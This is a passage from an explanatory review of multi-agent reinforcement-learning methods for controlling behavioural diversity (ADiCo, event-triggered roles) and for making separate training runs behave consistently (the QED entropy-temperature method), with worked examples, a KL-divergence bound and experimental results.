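3. Raise the current target if returns tend to be higher when the oscillation is up, and lower it if they tend to be higher when it is down.

Suppose the current diversity target is 0.8 and the target applied to the agents varies between 0.7 and 0.9. If the return is 0.86 at the low end and 0.90 at the high end, ADiCo raises the current target. Returns also rise because the agents are learning, so a filter removes slow trends from the returns before ADiCo compares them.

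Patel and Jerath tested ADiCo with three agents and five seeds. The agents' diversity settled at about 1.2 to 1.3 when they had three different goals, about 0.8 with two goals and near zero with one. In the three-goal task, ADiCo reached the same range from starting targets of 0, 0.5 and 1.0, and its returns were similar to those of the best of nine fixed targets. When the agents had to balance a load on a platform, ADiCo kept diversity low, while teams without a target became more diverse and failed with the heaviest load.

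ADiCo may find a diversity target that is only locally optimal, and it sets a single target for the whole team. Its filter can't remove every change in return unrelated to diversity. The method also tunes diversity to the proxy score. If a shaped reward gives too much credit for crowding around the ball, ADiCo will tend to set diversity at a level that suits crowding.

### Changing roles during an episode

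DiCo permanently assigns each agent one deviation, which is awkward when agents need to swap roles. *Events as Triggers for Behavioral Diversity in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Büchi, Flageat and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with the Pressure Plate task. One agent has to stand on a plate to hold a door open while its teammates go through. A teammate then holds down a second plate on the far side so that the first agent can follow.

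Their method assigns behaviours when something important happens, such as a door opening or a teammate dropping out. A hypernetwork, a network that produces weights for another network, then gives each agent a small adjustment to the shared policy, which the agent keeps until the next event. As in DiCo, the method rescales the adjustments to meet a diversity target, but it compares the behaviours in use rather than fixed agents.

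Of the methods compared, only this one solved Pressure Plate. When the researchers let the hypernetwork assign behaviours only at the start, the last agent stayed stuck behind the door. In a task where agents had to spread out to several targets, the full method completed at least 95% of episodes and DiCo about 80%. In football, the full method completed nearly all episodes, while DiCo and the other methods completed almost none.

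The hypernetwork sees every agent's observations, which may explain part of its advantage and makes it harder to use on robots that can't communicate. Someone also has to define the events in advance. The diversity target covers behaviours from many parallel copies of the environment, so a method could in principle meet it with teams whose members all act alike, as long as the teams differ from one another. Anyone who needs diversity within a team should measure it there as well.

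### Making separate runs behave alike

Hussing and colleagues treat similarity between runs as an aim of training alongside high return. They define the behavioural consistency of a training algorithm as

V = average over pairs of runs i, j and states s of D(πᵢ(·|s), πⱼ(·|s)),

where D measures the difference between two sets of action probabilities. Lower values mean more consistent runs. The states are those that agents trained with the algorithm tend to visit, so a difference in a situation no agent reaches doesn't count. An algorithm that always produced the same useless policy would score a perfect 0, so the measure makes sense only together with the return.

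If another run's policy were available, training could simply penalise differences from it. Usually it isn't available, so Hussing and colleagues pull every run towards the same fixed policy instead, which keeps the runs close to one another. They use the uniform policy, which gives every action the same probability. In practice this means adding an entropy bonus to the reward, with a weight α called the temperature. The best policy then has the form

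π(a|s) ∝ exp(Q(s, a)/α),

where Q(s, a) is the estimated return, including future entropy bonuses, from taking action a in state s.

Suppose two runs disagree at a fork. The first run's estimates are 10 for left and 9 for right, and the second run's are 9 and 10. The table shows how temperature affects the difference between their policies.

| Temperature α | Run 1 goes left | Run 2 goes left | KL divergence | Guaranteed limit |
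|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 98% | 2% | 3.86 | 8 |
| 1 | 73% | 27% | 0.46 | 2 |
| 4 | 56% | 44% | 0.03 | 0.5 |

The last column comes from a theorem. Let Δ be the largest difference between the two runs' estimates for any action in a state, which is 1 at the fork. If both runs use the same temperature, and it is at least Δ/κ for a chosen number κ, then

KL(π₁, π₂) ≤ 2κ.

The proof starts from the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities of an action:

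log[π₁(a)/π₂(a)] = [Q₁(a) − Q₂(a)]/α + log(Z₂/Z₁).

Here Z₁ and Z₂ are the sums that make each policy's probabilities add up to 1. The estimates differ by at most Δ, so their difference divided by α is at most κ. Each term in Z₂ is at most e^κ times the matching term in Z₁, so the last term of the expression is also at most κ. The KL divergence is the average of the expression over the first policy's actions, so it is at most 2κ.

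A high temperature makes agents choose poor actions more often, so it should last only as long as the runs disagree. Hussing and colleagues proved that in an idealised case the disagreement shrinks with every update, the temperature falls with it, and both runs approach the best return. A small error remains because the temperature never falls below a fixed minimum. The proof assumes that the two runs share a temperature based on both sets of estimates.

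An entropy bonus can make runs alike without making agents favour one of several equally good strategies. At the start of the 5 by 5 grid, "right" and "down" are equally good, so every agent with an entropy bonus should learn to choose each half the time. Run-to-run diversity would disappear because all the agents would have learned the same random behaviour.

### Two critics in place of two runs

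A real training run has no access to another run's estimates. Many algorithms already train two critics, networks that estimate the return of each action, because using two helps prevent overestimates. The practical method, Q-value Expectile Disagreement (QED), uses the difference between these critics as a stand-in for the difference between two runs.

In each state, QED samples eight actions from the current policy and compares the critics' estimates for each. It summarises the eight differences with an expectile, a kind of average that here gives more weight to the larger ones. The temperature is this expectile divided by k times the number of motor commands, where a smaller k requires more consistency. The algorithm's usual entropy setting acts as a minimum, so training proceeds normally once the critics agree.

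Hussing and colleagues checked the stand-in on their 18 control tasks. Tasks in which the two critics differed more early in training also had larger differences between the critics of separate runs, with an R² of 0.77. This supports using critics to judge which tasks are prone to disagreement. However, the critics in one run learn from the same data, so they may agree even when separate runs behave differently, for example if one run only ever practises going left and another only going right. The correlation between tasks doesn't show how often this happens.

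The main test ran two algorithms with ten seeds per task. SAC-LN is a version of the common algorithm SAC, and MAD-SAC also trains its critics on data from a learned model of the environment. QED reduced the KL divergence between runs by about two orders of magnitude with both algorithms. With a suitable k, returns did not fall. At the strictest settings, MAD-SAC's return fell by about 5% and SAC-LN's by more than 10%, partly because agents needed more experience to learn the tasks.

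Added randomness may explain part of the fall in KL divergence, since it lowers the divergence even if the agents' average actions stay equally far apart. But the distance between the agents' actions also fell, so they did act more alike. In *cheetah_run*, all three QED agents the researchers filmed began with the same wide jump, whereas three ordinary agents each started differently.

MAD-SAC also made returns more consistent across runs, narrowing their confidence interval by up to half. SAC-LN didn't narrow it, because some runs became unstable and failed. In *hopper_hop*, where returns usually vary widely, all MAD-SAC runs with k = 0.2 reached nearly the same return. In tasks with many motors, however, the KL divergence often stayed above 1, a threshold the researchers consider important for similar behaviour over many steps.

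### Why raising entropy everywhere fails

A high fixed temperature would also make runs alike and would be simpler than QED. But a more random policy gives more probability to actions that the agent has rarely or never tried, and a critic's estimates for those actions can be badly wrong.

Hussing and colleagues demonstrated this in a problem with one state and actions between −5 and 5. The reward had two equal peaks, at −2 and 2, but the agent learned only from recorded actions between −3 and 0. At a temperature of 0.1, the critic overestimated actions outside the recorded range, but the policy stayed narrow and settled on the peak at −2. At a temperature of 0.15, the policy spread over the whole action range. Training then used the critic's errors to compute new estimates, which made the errors grow, and the policy drifted towards more positive actions that the critic overestimated.

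On the 18 control tasks, too, fixed temperatures reduced the divergence between MAD-SAC runs, but more of the runs ended with low returns. At the lowest divergence, the average return was about 7% below QED's. QED, however, depends on an algorithm that can handle unfamiliar actions, which is probably why it worked better with MAD-SAC than with SAC-LN.

### When to preserve differences and when to remove them

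Consistent runs are most useful for measuring the effect of a change to the reward, because differences between ordinary runs can hide that effect, as they did with the language models that had to decide when to speak. Consistency also helps when users expect an updated agent to behave like the old one.

Differences between runs are worth keeping while a designer is still finding out which behaviours the reward allows, or when the designer needs several strategies for game testing or practice partners. Hussing and colleagues leave open when to preserve this diversity and when to eliminate it. One reasonable approach is to explore with varied runs, correct the reward or choose a strategy, and only then train for consistency.

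Agents can all behave the same way and still be wrong. The CoinRun agents that ran past the coin were consistent across seeds, and so were the hunters that nearly always settled for hares. Removing differences can also hide evidence that training left the goal unsettled, such as when some maze agents went to the yellow gem and others to the line. If a consistency method had sent them all to the gem, a tester might have concluded that the reward required it, even though ten runs made alike by design provide little more evidence about the reward than one.

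QED also doesn't let the designer choose which behaviour the runs share. A designer who already has an approved agent can use the more direct method of penalising new agents for differing from that agent's policy instead of from the uniform policy. The new agents should then keep the approved agent's habits, including any faults the approval tests missed, in the situations where training applies the penalty.
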